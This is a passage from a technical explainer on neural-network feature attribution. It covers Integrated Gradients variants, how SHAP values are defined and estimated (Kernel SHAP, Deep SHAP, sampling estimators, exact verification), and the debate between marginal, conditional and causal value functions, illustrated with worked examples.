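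With enough small steps, the IG² scores add up to the prediction minus the output at the altered picture. IG² doesn't guarantee linearity. It doesn't guarantee implementation invariance either, because two networks can compute the same function with different hidden-layer activations. The method also conflicts somewhat with the 2017 advice against baselines made by small, targeted alterations. Zhuo and Ge say their baseline differs from an adversarial example because they steer towards a real image of another class, but the result can still be unlike anything in the training data.

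### Weighting the gradients differently

Two methods from 2026 keep the straight line but change how much each gradient counts. Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, average the scores over baselines spread evenly along the line itself. A gradient at stage α then counts only for the baselines that come before it, which are a fraction α of the total. The average therefore simplifies to a single integral:

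(x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ α × ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

In the running example, this gives (8/9, 4/9). These sum to 4/3, the prediction minus the average output along the line, so completeness holds only in this modified form. Linearity, symmetry, implementation invariance and the dummy property still hold.

Kamalov and colleagues added random noise to the gradients of three small functions, each with three inputs, and computed the scores 1,000 times. The weighting reduced the variance of the scores to about a third, but they didn't test it on neural networks. It also shrinks the scores. For a linear function, the scores halve while their standard deviation falls only to about 58%, so the noise is about 15% larger relative to the scores. The weighting also seems badly suited to image classifiers that saturate early, because it gives less weight to the dark copies of the image, where the output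 rises, and more to the brighter copies, where the output is flat.

Entropy-regularised Integrated Gradients, from Myana and colleagues, divides the change in output at each step among the features. Feature i's share is

exp(g_i²/τ) / [sum over all features j of exp(g_j²/τ)],

where g_i is its slope and τ is a setting that makes the shares more equal as it increases. The shares always add up to 1, so completeness holds. A black pixel can get credit even with a black baseline, because the factor x_i − x′_i no longer appears. But an unused feature also gets credit, which violates the dummy property. For the function f(x1, x2) = x1 and the recommended τ = 3, x2 gets about 42% of the change in output despite having no effect on it.

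Myana and colleagues tested the method on eleven image classifiers. For the six that they ran on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the gains depend heavily on the metric:

- **Fidelity:** The average lead over the strongest competing methods was only 0.44%. These metrics add or remove pixels in order of their scores and track the network's confidence or accuracy.
- **Localisation:** The method did about 28% better than the next best on measures of how well the high-scoring pixels match the object's outline. These measures, too, mark down correct credit to the background.
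- **Stability:** The scores were about 55 times more stable on average, measured by their largest change under small random alterations to the image. On the one stability metric that adjusts for the size of the scores, the advantage was between 1.4 and 13 times.

A map that gave every pixel the same share would also be very stable, but it would not show which pixels mattered. Myana and colleagues found that raising τ further kept reducing the measured noise, while fidelity and localisation got worse.

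## How does SHAP divide a prediction, and how is it computed for a network?

SHAP works by switching features on one at a time and measuring how much each one changes the output. Because the result can depend on the order, each feature's score is its average effect over all possible orders. The running example, f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) at (2, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0), has only two orders:

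| Order | Output at each step | Effect of x1 | Effect of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1, then x2 | 0, 1, 2 | 1 | 1 |
| x2, then x1 | 0, 0, 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Average | – | 3/2 | 1/2 |

The averages, 3/2 and 1/2, are the Shapley values. Shapley values always satisfy completeness, because the effects in each order add up to the total change in the output, so their averages do too.

With more features, many orders lead to the same comparison. If x1 comes fourth, for example, its effect depends on which three features came before it but not on how those three were arranged. The usual formula therefore goes through sets of features instead of orders. It needs a value function v(S), which gives the model's output when only the features in the set S are present. In baseline SHAP, the absent features take their baseline values, so the running example has v(∅) = 0, v({1}) = 1, v({2}) = 0 and v({1, 2}) = 2,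 where ∅ is the empty set. For n features, the score of feature i is

φ_i = sum over all sets S without i of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

The first bracket is the weight given to S. It is the share of the n! orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. There are |S|! ways to arrange the features before i and (n − |S| − 1)! ways to arrange those after it. The weights for each set size add up to 1/n. With three features, the empty set gets a weight of 1/3, the two sets of one feature get 1/6 each, and the set of two gets 1/3. The second bracket is the effect of adding i to the features in S.

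For the product x1 × x2 × x3, with all three values equal to 1 and a baseline of 0, the output stays at 0 until the last feature changes from 0 to 1. Each feature comes last in one third of the orders, where its effect is 1, and has no effect in the rest, so its average effect, which is its score, is 1/3.

In *InstaSHAP*, Enouen and Liu (2025) recommend another form of the definition as more intuitive. It splits the output into the effect of each feature alone and the extra effect of each combination, then divides each extra effect equally among the features involved. In the running example, x1 alone adds 1 and x2 alone adds nothing, but together they add 2. Each feature gets half of the extra 1, which again gives 3/2 for x1 and 1/2 for x2.

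### A linear model with switches

Lundberg and Lee's 2017 paper treats an explanation as a small model in its own right. Each feature has a switch z_i, which is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent, and the explanation is a linear function of the switches:

g(z) = φ_0 + φ_1 z_1 + ... + φ_n z_n.

The constant φ_0 is the reference prediction, and the other coefficients are the scores. For the running example, g(z) = 1.5 z_1 + 0.5 z_2.

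The six earlier methods that Lundberg and Lee unified all use this form, but "absent" means something different in each:

- **LIME:** An absent word has a count of zero, and an absent patch of an image takes the average colour of its surroundings.
- **DeepLIFT:** An absent feature takes a reference value that the user chooses.
- **Layer-wise relevance propagation:** An absent feature is set to zero.
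- **Shapley regression values:** The user retrains the model without the absent features.
- **Shapley sampling values:** The absent features take values from the training data, and the user averages the outputs. This is the method of Štrumbelj and Kononenko.
- **Quantitative Input Influence:** This broader framework includes a sampling method nearly identical to Shapley sampling values.

A linear model of the switches can't represent joint effects, so it usually fits some sets badly. In the running example, g correctly gives 0 when both features are absent and 2 when both are present. But it gives 1.5 instead of 1 with x1 alone, and 0.5 instead of 0 with x2 alone. Both errors are 0.5 because the linear model splits the joint effect equally between the two features.

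### Kernel SHAP: the scores as a regression

If an explanation is a linear model, one can look for its coefficients by linear regression. Each set of features is a data point, and v(S) is the value to predict. LIME already fits a linear model in this way, but it chooses the weights of the data points by rule of thumb, and the coefficients are generally not the Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee found weights that do give the Shapley values, and they named the resulting method Kernel SHAP. It minimises

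sum over sets S of π(S) × [v(S) − g(S)]²,

where g(S) is the linear model's output when the features in S are present. For a set of s features, the weight is

π(S) = (n − 1) / [C(n, s) × s × (n − s)],

where C(n, s) is the number of sets of that size. Very small and very large sets get the largest weights. With ten features, a set of one feature counts 70 times as much as a set of five.

To see where these weights come from, consider the gap between the scores of two features, i and j. In the Shapley formula, a set that contains both features or neither has the same effect on both scores, so it leaves the gap unchanged. A set S that contains i but not j raises the score of i by v(S) × (s − 1)!(n − s)!/n! and lowers the score of j by v(S) × s!(n − s − 1)!/n!. Adding these together, S widens the gap by

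v(S) × (s − 1)!(n − s − 1)! / (n − 1)!.

In the regression, the gap also depends only on sets that contain exactly one of the two features, each in proportion to its weight. The gaps therefore match if π(S) is proportional to (s − 1)!(n − s − 1)!, and writing out C(n, s) in factorials shows that it is. If all the gaps match and the scores have the correct total, the scores match too.

The total is correct because the weight π(S) is infinite for the empty set, where s = 0, and for the full set, where n − s = 0. In both cases, the formula divides by zero. Any error on these two sets would carry an infinite penalty, so the linear model has to fit them exactly. φ_0 must therefore equal v(∅), and φ_0 plus all the scores must equal the full prediction. Some software approximates the infinite weights with very large numbers, which can cause numerical problems. Using these two constraints to solve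 for two of the coefficients avoids this.

In the running example, the constraints give φ_0 = 0 and φ_1 + φ_2 = 2. The remaining sets, {1} and {2}, each have a weight of 1/2, so the regression minimises

1/2 × (1 − φ_1)² + 1/2 × (0 − φ_2)².

Replacing φ_2 with 2 − φ_1 turns this into 1/2 × (1 − φ_1)² + 1/2 × (2 − φ_1)², which is smallest at φ_1 = 1.5, halfway between 1 and 2. So φ_2 = 0.5, and the regression gives the same scores as averaging over the two orders.

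While writing their paper, Lundberg and Lee discovered that econometricians had published an equivalent result in 1988. The regression is useful in practice because it can use a sample of the sets, and each sampled set helps estimate all the scores at once. In tests on two decision trees, one using 10 features and the other using 3 of 100, Kernel SHAP needed fewer runs of the model than Shapley sampling values to reach the same accuracy. LIME's scores could differ substantially from those of the other two methods.

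### Deep SHAP: one layer at a time

Kernel SHAP needs only the model's outputs, so it works for any kind of model. Deep SHAP is specific to neural networks, and it uses their structure to avoid going through sets of features at all. It adapts DeepLIFT's backward pass as follows:

1. Run the network on the input and on the reference input, and record the change at every neuron.
2. For each simple component, such as a weighted sum or a ReLU, work out the Shapley values of the component's own inputs.
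3. Divide each of these values by the change in the corresponding input. The result is a multiplier, the average change in the component's output per unit change in that input.
4. Multiply the multipliers along each route from a feature to the output, and add up the routes.
5. Multiply the total by the feature's own change.

Step 2 is easy because the components are simple. A ReLU has only one input, which gets all the credit. For the maximum of n numbers, Lundberg and Lee give an algorithm that takes roughly n² steps instead of going through all 2^n subsets of them.

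In the running example, the weighted sum x1 + x2 − 1 has a multiplier of 1 for each feature. The sum rises from −1 to 2 while the ReLU's output rises from 0 to 2, so the ReLU's multiplier is 2/3. The scores are therefore 2 × 2/3 = 4/3 and 1 × 2/3 = 2/3. These match the Integrated Gradients scores but differ from the Shapley values, which are 3/2 and 1/2. Each component's values are exact, but combining them by multiplication treats the network as if it were linear.

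The scores can also depend on how a network arranges its calculations. Sundararajan and Najmi demonstrate this with the product of three features, each equal to 1, with a baseline of 0:

| Method | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep SHAP on (x1 × x2) × x3 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Deep SHAP on x1 × (x2 × x3) | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Shapley values | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

In the first version, the last multiplication has two inputs, x3 and the product of x1 and x2. Each input gets half of the credit, and the product's half is then divided between x1 and x2. The second version multiplies x1 by the product of x2 and x3, so x1 gets half of the credit and x2 and x3 share the rest. Both results violate symmetry, and the difference between them violates implementation invariance. Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that the axioms used to justify Shapley values do not carry over to Deep SHAP.

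Deep SHAP's advantage is speed. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) compare 24 algorithms in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* and note that the computation Deep SHAP needs grows only with the size of the network and the number of reference inputs. But its error is systematic, so running it for longer doesn't bring the scores closer to the Shapley values. Shallow ShapNets, also in the survey, give exact baseline SHAP values quickly, but only for networks with a single hidden layer whose neurons have a few inputs each. Such networks predict less accurately than ordinary deep ones.

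### Why exact scores are expensive

A model with n features has 2^n sets of features, so each extra feature doubles the work. Twenty features form about a million sets. Sixty-four form about 18 billion billion, which would take more than 580,000 years to go through at a million sets per second. If SHAP uses a background distribution instead of a single baseline, then for each set it must run the model once per background input.

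SHAP scores can be computed quickly and exactly for some models. A linear model's scores follow directly from its weights and the average feature values. Fast exact algorithms exist for decision trees, and they also work for collections of trees that add up their outputs, because the scores add up in the same way. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* that the problem is much harder if the trees vote on a category instead. They also proved that it is hard for several kinds of neural network, even with baseline SHAP, the simplest version. "Hard" here means that a method guaranteed to be fast on every such network would also provide a fast way to solve a large family of problems for which none is known.

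One of these hardness proofs relies on completeness, the property that the scores add up to the prediction minus the average output. Suppose a network outputs 0 or 1, and the background distribution makes every possible input equally likely. Anyone who can compute the scores can then work out the average output, and from it the number of inputs for which the network outputs 1. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025) shows that this kind of counting is hard even for a network with a single hidden layer and binary values. These results concern the worst case, and computing the scores for a particular network may be much easier.

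### Estimating the scores from a sample

Permutation sampling is the simplest way to estimate Shapley values. It draws random orders of the features, switches the features on one at a time in each order, and averages each feature's effect across the orders. Each order takes about n evaluations of v and gives an effect for every feature.

In the running example, one random order gives either (1, 1) or (2, 0). Both have the correct total of 2, but each score is off by 0.5. Checking completeness therefore can't reveal sampling error. Nor can it for Kernel SHAP, which constrains the scores to have the correct total. Averaging over 100 random orders reduces the typical error to about 0.05, and reducing it tenfold again would take 10,000 orders.

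A simple improvement is to sample in pairs. Whenever the method evaluates a set, it also evaluates the complement, which consists of all the other features. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, explain why this helps. They split the value function into two parts:

- The odd part, [v(S) − v(complement of S)] / 2, changes sign when S is swapped for its complement.
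- The even part, [v(S) + v(complement of S)] / 2, stays the same.

The even part has no effect on the Shapley values. Reversing an order puts the features that came before i after it, so the effect of i on the even part keeps its size but changes sign, and the two effects cancel. An unpaired sample includes random variation from the even part, and pairing removes it. In the running example, one order and its reverse give (1, 1) and (2, 0), which average to the exact scores. One such pair also gives the exact scores for any function whose joint effects involve at most two features at a time.

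When three or more features have a joint effect, pairing each order with its reverse still removes the variation from the even part, but the odd part can vary from one pair to the next. For the product of three features, the order x1, x2, x3 gives scores of (0, 0, 1) and its reverse gives (1, 0, 0). Their average, (1/2, 0, 1/2), is closer than either to the exact scores of 1/3 each.

The best estimator also depends on the number of features. When Chen and colleagues compared estimators on tree models, paired Kernel SHAP converged fastest with 10 and 79 features. With 280 features, the fastest methods estimated each feature's SHAP value separately and took more samples for the features whose effects varied most. These methods probably did well because many of the 280 features had little effect and needed few samples.

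Another option is to reduce the number of features by dividing an image into patches, or a text into phrases, and giving each group one score. One common test of SHAP estimators divides each photograph into a 4 by 4 grid, which leaves 16 features and 65,536 sets, few enough to evaluate them all. The scores are less detailed, though, because a patch's score doesn't show which of its pixels mattered. In a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, each patch would contain 3,136 pixels.

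If users need explanations for many inputs, they can train a second network to produce the scores. FastSHAP trains this network to minimise the Kernel SHAP error, averaged over many inputs and many sets of features, so it doesn't need correct Shapley values as training examples. The trained network returns all the scores for a new input in a single run. These scores are approximate and vary from one training run to the next. If they don't add up to the correct total, FastSHAP divides the difference equally among the features.

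### How accurate are the estimates?

Fumagalli and colleagues also used the odd part to build an estimator, OddSHAP. It evaluates pairs of sets, uses a quick tree model to find the most important joint effects, and fits a regression that includes only odd terms. They compared it with ten other estimators on eight models, allowing about 100 evaluations per feature. The table shows the mean squared errors for five of the models. The errors depend on the scale of each model's output, so only numbers in the same row are comparable. Leverage SHAP is an improved version of Kernel SHAP.

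| Model | Features | Sets evaluated | Permutation sampling | Leverage SHAP | OddSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (network) | 14 | 1,440 | 0.00062 | 0.000077 | 0.000046 |
| Photographs (network) | 16 | 1,705 | 0.00012 | 0.000035 | 0.000013 |
| Cancer (trees) | 30 | 2,281 | 0.00011 | 0.000032 | 0.0000042 |
| Health survey (trees) | 79 | 5,864 | 0.0035 | 0.00062 | 0.000058 |
| Crime (trees) | 101 | 11,126 | 2.7 | 0.75 | 0.13 |

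The squared error of permutation sampling was 9 to 81 times that of OddSHAP on seven of the eight models, and about 10,000 times on the eighth, a model of property values. This error is inversely proportional to the number of evaluations, so on the first seven models permutation sampling would need roughly 9 to 81 times as many evaluations to match OddSHAP's error.

Only two of the eight models are neural networks, and on both, OddSHAP was less accurate than an estimator called RegressionMSR, whose errors were about a quarter to a third lower. The test relies on tree models because their exact Shapley values can be computed even with 101 features, but results on trees may not carry over to networks. Another estimator, which assumes no joint effects of five or more features, beat OddSHAP on the cancer model, but its squared error on the two networks was 35 to 41 times OddSHAP's. Fumagalli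 and colleagues infer that joint effects of this many features are negligible in most tree models but remain important in networks.

*ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer estimator that chooses its sets as it runs. It fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to pick the pair of sets that should reduce the remaining uncertainty most. In tests on 15 prediction problems with 13 to 111 features, it had the lowest error on average at every budget from 256 to 8,192 evaluations, and it sometimes matched OddSHAP's accuracy with about half as many. Choosing the sets takes from under a minute for 1,024 evaluations to about 15 minutes for 8,192 on the larger problems, so the method is worthwhile when each evaluation takes a tenth of a second or more. At a hundredth of a second, OddSHAP reaches a given accuracy sooner.

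To measure an estimator's error on a network, researchers need the network's exact scores. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) computes them without evaluating every set. It uses techniques for proving that a network's output stays within certain limits, which can cover a whole group of sets at once. In the running example, adding x1 raises the output by at least 1 and at most 2, whether or not x2 is present, so the score of x1 must lie between 1 and 2. The method then splits the group into sets with x2 and sets without it. The effect of x1 is exactly 2 with x2 and exactly 1 without it, and the average of the two is the exact score, 1.5. In a larger network, the method keeps splitting groups until the limits are tight enough, and it stops splitting a group once its upper and lower limits meet.

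On a network that reads handwritten digits, with the image divided into an 8 by 8 grid, Verified SHAP found the exact scores for all 64 patches in 34 seconds. It was this fast because the output was constant across very large groups of sets. The result is for a single image, and networks trained on tables of data were less predictable:

- The largest exact solution was for 25 features, or about 34 million sets, and took a median of 316 seconds. The standard exact program ran out of memory beyond about a million sets.
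- For a model with 60 features, the method took 13 seconds to pin down every score to within 10% of the network's output, but it didn't reach 1% within the ten-minute limit.
- On three other datasets with fewer than 60 features, it couldn't find tight limits at all.

Boetius and colleagues then used the exact scores to test ordinary estimators on networks. On the three largest problems with exact solutions, Kernel SHAP and TreeMSR, a version of RegressionMSR, both ran out of memory before they could match the accuracy of Verified SHAP. Leverage SHAP was more accurate than Kernel SHAP, as it had been on smaller problems. TreeMSR's accuracy varied widely between datasets, which earlier tests on tree models had not shown.

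A single run of an estimator is much faster than Verified SHAP, but it doesn't show how far off the scores might be. Repeating the run shows how much they vary. On a network that classifies mushrooms, 100 runs of Kernel SHAP at the largest sample size took 346 seconds, while computing the exact scores took 25 seconds.

Chen and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes sampled scores also report whether the scores had converged. Some programs stop sampling once the estimated error falls below a chosen threshold. But even a small error can reverse the order of two features with similar scores, so Chen and colleagues suggest sampling until the ranking is very unlikely to change.

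## What does it mean for a feature to be absent?

To calculate v(S), SHAP needs the model's output with some features absent. But a trained network requires a number for every input, so SHAP has to fill in the absent features. Different ways of filling them in can give different scores, even with no sampling error.

Three ways are in common use. In the formulas, x_S stands for the present features' actual values, X for a random input, and "rest" for the absent features:

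- **Baseline SHAP:** The absent features take their values from a single reference input x′, so v(S) = f(x_S, x′_rest).
- **Marginal SHAP:** The absent features take their values from random inputs in the background distribution, and v(S) is the average output, E[f(x_S, X_rest)].
- **Conditional SHAP:** The absent features take their values only from inputs that match the present features, so v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].

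Suppose a loan model uses age and years worked, and the applicant is 20. When age is present and years worked is absent, marginal SHAP fills in years worked from applicants of every age, so it may run the model on a 20-year-old who has worked for 35 years. Conditional SHAP fills in years worked from other 20-year-olds. The two methods would agree if the features were independent.

Marginal SHAP equals the average of the baseline SHAP scores over all the background inputs, as Chen and colleagues note in their 2022 survey. It copies all the absent features from the same background input, which preserves their relationships with each other. Some versions draw each absent feature separately, which can change even the sum of the scores. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of x1 × x2, where both features are 0 or both are 1, with equal chance. The average output is 1/2, but separate draws give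 an average of 1/4. At (1, 1), where the output is 1, the scores therefore add up to 1/2 if the features are drawn together and 3/4 if they are drawn separately.

Baseline SHAP is the easiest to compute, but like Integrated Gradients, it needs a suitable baseline. The 2022 survey includes a model that uses height, weight and gender. With a baseline of all zeros, a man's gender scores 0 if the data code men as 0 and −10 if they code men as 1, although the model's predictions are the same. For classifiers, *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (Izzo, Lipani and colleagues, 2020) proposes a baseline whose output equals the decision threshold, such as 0.5. The scores then show which features moved the prediction above or below the threshold. In the paper's tests, this baseline ranked features about as well as a background distribution did, but the computation needed to find it grows exponentially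 with the number of hidden layers.

### The definition and the software

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values in 2017 with the conditional value function. Because this function is hard to compute, they offered two simplifying assumptions. If the features are independent, marginal SHAP gives the same result. If the model is also linear, one can set the absent features to their averages, which is baseline SHAP with the average input as the baseline.

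Most commonly used software computes the simplified versions. The SHAP library's general-purpose Kernel explainer replaces an absent feature with the values it takes in a background dataset, so it computes marginal SHAP, or baseline SHAP if the user supplies only one background input. The library's Deep explainer also averages over background inputs, although its documentation still describes it as approximating conditional expectations. For decision trees, the library computes marginal SHAP if the user provides background data. Otherwise it uses the number of training examples that went down each branch, a method the 2022 survey classes as an approximation to conditional SHAP.

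Captum's *kernel shap* and *Shapley Value Sampling* both start from a baseline and switch features on. For conditional SHAP, the R package shapr offers a broad range of estimation methods, according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026).

### When two features always agree

The gap between the definition and the software matters most when features duplicate each other. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use the model f(x1, x2) = x1, which ignores x2. In the data, x2 always equals x1, and both are 0 or 1 with equal chance. At (1, 1), the value functions are:

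| Features present | Marginal v(S) | Conditional v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x1 | 1 | 1 |
| x2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Marginal and conditional SHAP differ only when x2 alone is present. Marginal SHAP then draws x1 at random, so the average output stays at 1/2. Conditional SHAP draws x1 given x2 = 1, which implies x1 = 1, so the output is 1. Marginal SHAP therefore gives the scores (1/2, 0). With conditional SHAP, whichever feature comes first gets 1/2 and the other gets 0, so averaging over the two orders gives (1/4, 1/4).

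Imperfect correlation has a milder effect. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) considers the linear model x1 + 2x2 + 3x3 at (1, 1, 1), where every feature follows a bell curve with mean zero and variance one. Marginal SHAP gives scores of (1, 2, 3). If x2 and x3 have a correlation of ρ and x1 is independent of both, conditional SHAP gives (1, 2 + ρ/2, 3 − ρ/2). At ρ = 0.8, the scores are (1, 2.4, 2.6). As ρ approaches 1, the scores for x2 and x3 both approach 2.5.

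### Credit for features the model doesn't use

In the duplicate example, conditional SHAP gives x2 half the credit although the model ignores it. This violates the dummy property as applied to the model. Shapley values still satisfy the property with respect to the value function, where x2 is not a dummy because adding it changes v(S). Sundararajan and Najmi object that people naturally read the property as a guarantee about the model.

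Their example is f(x, y) = y², which ignores x. Nearly all the data are split equally between the inputs (1, 1) and (1, 2), so the average output is about 2.5. The input (5, 5) is very rare, and its output is 25, which leaves 22.5 to divide between the two features. No other input has x = 5, so knowing x identifies the input, and v({x}) is 25. The same is true of y, so each feature scores 11.25, half of the total.

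Every feature gets the same score if each of an input's values is unique in the training data, as continuous measurements often are, and the method looks for exact matches. Whichever feature is added first singles out the input and gets all the credit. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients and noted that adding a tiny amount of noise to the data would give body mass index and sex identical scores. Accepting near matches avoids this, but the scores then depend on how near a match has to be.

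The diabetes model used only three of its ten features: body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement. Conditional SHAP gave non-zero scores to the other seven, while baseline SHAP gave them zero.

A feature's conditional score can also fall when its value and the output both rise. In another of their examples, f(x, y) = 100x + y, and the data consist of (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1) in equal shares. Raising y from 0 to 1 while x stays at 1 raises the output from 100 to 101 but lowers y's score from about 16.1 to −7.9, because y = 0 occurs only with x = 1 and so signals a high output.

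Sundararajan and Najmi also argue that conditional SHAP violates linearity, but their example changes the list of features. They score y² with y as the only feature and x with x as the only feature, then compare those scores with the ones for y² + x, where both are features. If both features are listed throughout, y scores 11.25 for y², 2 for x and 13.25 for the sum, so linearity holds. It always holds for a fixed distribution and a fixed list of features, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. The large failures they report for a pair of decision trees presumably have the same cause, since each tree may use different features.

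Conditional scores depend on which features the user lists, including features that are not inputs to the model. Chen, Janizek and colleagues show this on health-survey data from 25,535 people. They trained a linear model on age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference to predict death within five years. When they added body mass index to the list of features to explain, body mass index received credit and the other features' scores became relatively smaller, although the model had not changed.

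### The causal argument for marginal SHAP

Janzing and colleagues argue that the approximation in the software is the right definition. Their argument depends on distinguishing a real feature of a person or object from the number entered into the model. An applicant's real age limits how many years they can have worked, but someone can enter any two numbers for age and years worked. Those numbers cause the model's output, regardless of what causes what in the real world.

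To measure the effect of one input, one should therefore set it by hand and leave the others as they were. Causal inference has a notation for this, do(X_S = x_S), which distinguishes setting a variable from merely observing it. For the inputs of a model,

E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_rest)],

which is the marginal value function. In the duplicate example, observing that x2 = 1 reveals that x1 = 1, but typing a 1 into the second input does nothing to the first. Conditional SHAP treats these as the same, so x2 gets credit for the effect of x1.

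The argument does not depend on knowledge of real-world causes and supports no conclusions about them. It has influenced practice, since the documentation for the SHAP library's tree explainer now cites the paper for its treatment of dependent features.

Janzing and colleagues also compare marginal and conditional SHAP on linear models, using simulated data and motion data from smartphones. They take w_i(x_i − mean of x_i) as the correct score for each feature and find that marginal SHAP comes closer to it. But for a linear model this formula is the marginal SHAP score, so the tests are circular and add no support to the causal argument.

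### Inputs that cannot occur

The main objection to marginal SHAP is that it relies on a model's outputs for impossible inputs, which may mean very little. The training data would not include a 20-year-old with 35 years of work experience, so the network's output for one could be almost anything.

This can matter a lot, as a small change to the duplicate example shows. Let h(x1, x2) = x1 + 100 × x1 × (1 − x2). On the two inputs that occur, (0, 0) and (1, 1), h equals x1. On (1, 0), which never occurs, h equals 101. When only x1 is present, marginal SHAP averages the outputs at (1, 0) and (1, 1), so v({1}) = (101 + 1)/2 = 51. The scores at (1, 1) are then 25.5 for x1 and −25 for x2. They correctly sum to 1/2, but almost all of their size comes from (1, 0), an input no applicant could have. Conditional SHAP never uses that input and still gives (1/4, 1/4).

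Sarpong and Commey attribute a similar objection to Aas, Jullum and Løland, who argued in the context of risk management that marginal SHAP can give implausibly large scores to highly correlated features. The large scores for h describe the function correctly, and they could be useful to a developer who fears that faulty data might contain (1, 0). But they are a poor explanation of why the model gave this applicant this prediction.

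Conditional SHAP avoids the problem only if it can estimate the missing values well, and it may need a different conditional distribution for each of the 2^n sets of features. The 2022 survey describes several approaches:

- Average the outputs for similar inputs in the data.
- Assume that the features follow a simple distribution, such as a multivariate bell curve.
- Train a generative model to fill in the absent features.
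- Train a second network, a surrogate, to predict the original model's output from any subset of the features.

The survey rates the generative and surrogate approaches as the most promising. But outside simple simulations, nobody knows the true conditional averages, so it is hard to tell how accurate an estimate is. For conditional importance across a whole dataset, *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* develops confidence intervals with guaranteed coverage, which shapr doesn't provide.

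Realistic replacements can also carry information. Lu (2025), in *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations*, examined a version of the language model BERT that classified the film review "plot is fun but confusing" as negative. With "confusing" replaced by "vague", the probability of "negative" was 0.71 if "plot" stayed and 0.82 if "script" replaced it. This comparison suggests that "plot" counts against the negative classification, but Lu's reference ranking puts it second among the words that support it. Random replacement words also misplaced "plot" in most trials. The reference ranking is open to question because Lu chose it by testing rankings that language researchers had suggested.

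### True to the model or true to the data?

Chen, Janizek and colleagues propose settling the disagreement by choosing the method that suits the purpose. They recommend marginal SHAP, which is "true to the model", for understanding a particular model, and conditional SHAP, which is "true to the data", for learning about the world through a model. They tested one application of each.

The first was a model of loan defaults, trained on data from the lender LendingClub. The researchers ranked each applicant's features by score, set up to ten of them to their averages in that order, and measured how far the predicted log odds of default fell. The log odds fell much further when features were ranked by marginal score. But this model is linear in the log odds, so a feature's marginal score is exactly how far the log odds fall when that feature is set to its average. No other ranking could have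 produced a larger fall, so the test illustrates the marginal definition but isn't independent evidence for it.

The second application was more informative, because the correct answer didn't depend on either method. The researchers used measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of those genes, plus noise. They fitted a lasso, a type of linear model that sets many weights to zero, and ranked the genes by the average size of their scores. At every cutoff, the conditional SHAP ranking included more of the 40 genes than the marginal SHAP ranking. A lasso tends to keep a few genes from a correlated group and drop the rest, and conditional SHAP gives some credit to the dropped genes.

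When the researchers replaced the lasso with an elastic net, which spreads its weights over correlated genes, marginal SHAP did about as well as conditional SHAP had done on the lasso. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while preparing the conditional scores took six hours. Both experiments used linear models, so they don't show how the proposal works for neural networks.

The settlement is a reasonable rule for choosing a value function, but its slogans are overstated. Marginal SHAP is true to the whole function h, including its behaviour on an input that never occurs. Conditional SHAP still divides the model's prediction among the features, so if the model is wrong about the world, the scores will be too. It also gives the same scores to models that agree on every input that can occur. For example, if x1 and x2 are duplicates, a model that uses only x1 and one that uses only x2 both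 get scores of (1/4, 1/4).

This affects audits for discrimination. Suppose a lender leaves gender out of its model, and conditional SHAP still gives gender a high score. Sundararajan and Najmi worry that an auditor would wrongly conclude that the model uses gender. Chen, Janizek and colleagues see the score as a way to detect a model that relies on gender indirectly, through features correlated with it. Both have a point, because the score shows only that gender carries information about the prediction. The auditor also has to check which features the model takes as inputs.

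Conditional SHAP doesn't guarantee a stable ranking of correlated features either. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that if two such features play symmetrical causal roles, conditional SHAP can rank them in opposite orders for equally good models. If their effects differ, conditional SHAP can separate them.

In a study described in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts rated as clearest the version that draws a value for each absent feature separately, although this version makes the problem of impossible inputs worse. An explanation can therefore be easy to follow and still rest on unrealistic comparisons.

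Near-duplicate features are often simpler to score as a group. In the duplicate example, x1 and x2 together score 1/2 under both marginal and conditional SHAP. The SHAP library can cluster features by correlation, which can help find such groups.

### Adding causal knowledge

Neither marginal nor conditional SHAP accounts for which features cause which in the real world. Two variants do, using a causal graph, which is a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. In causal Shapley values, as *ExplainerPFN* (2026) summarises them, setting a feature to its value updates its effects in the assumed graph but not its causes. Asymmetric Shapley values keep the conditional value function but average only over orders in which causes come before their effects.

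Suppose that x1 causes x2, and x2 is always an exact copy. At (1, 1), the scores for a model that uses only x1 and for one that uses only x2 are:

| Method | Model f = x1 | Model f = x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal SHAP | (1/2, 0) | (0, 1/2) |
| Conditional SHAP | (1/4, 1/4) | (1/4, 1/4) |
| Causal Shapley values | (1/2, 0) | (1/4, 1/4) |
| Asymmetric Shapley values | (1/2, 0) | (1/2, 0) |

For the model that uses only x2, causal Shapley values give x1 some credit because setting x1 to 1 also makes x2 equal 1. For the model that uses only x1, they give x2 no credit because changing x2 doesn't change x1, its cause. Asymmetric Shapley values assign all the credit to x1, the original cause, in both models.

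*Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) criticises marginal SHAP for leaving out indirect effects and conditional SHAP for letting credit flow backwards from effects to causes. Its alternative, DAG-SHAP, intervenes on the arrows of the graph instead of on the features.

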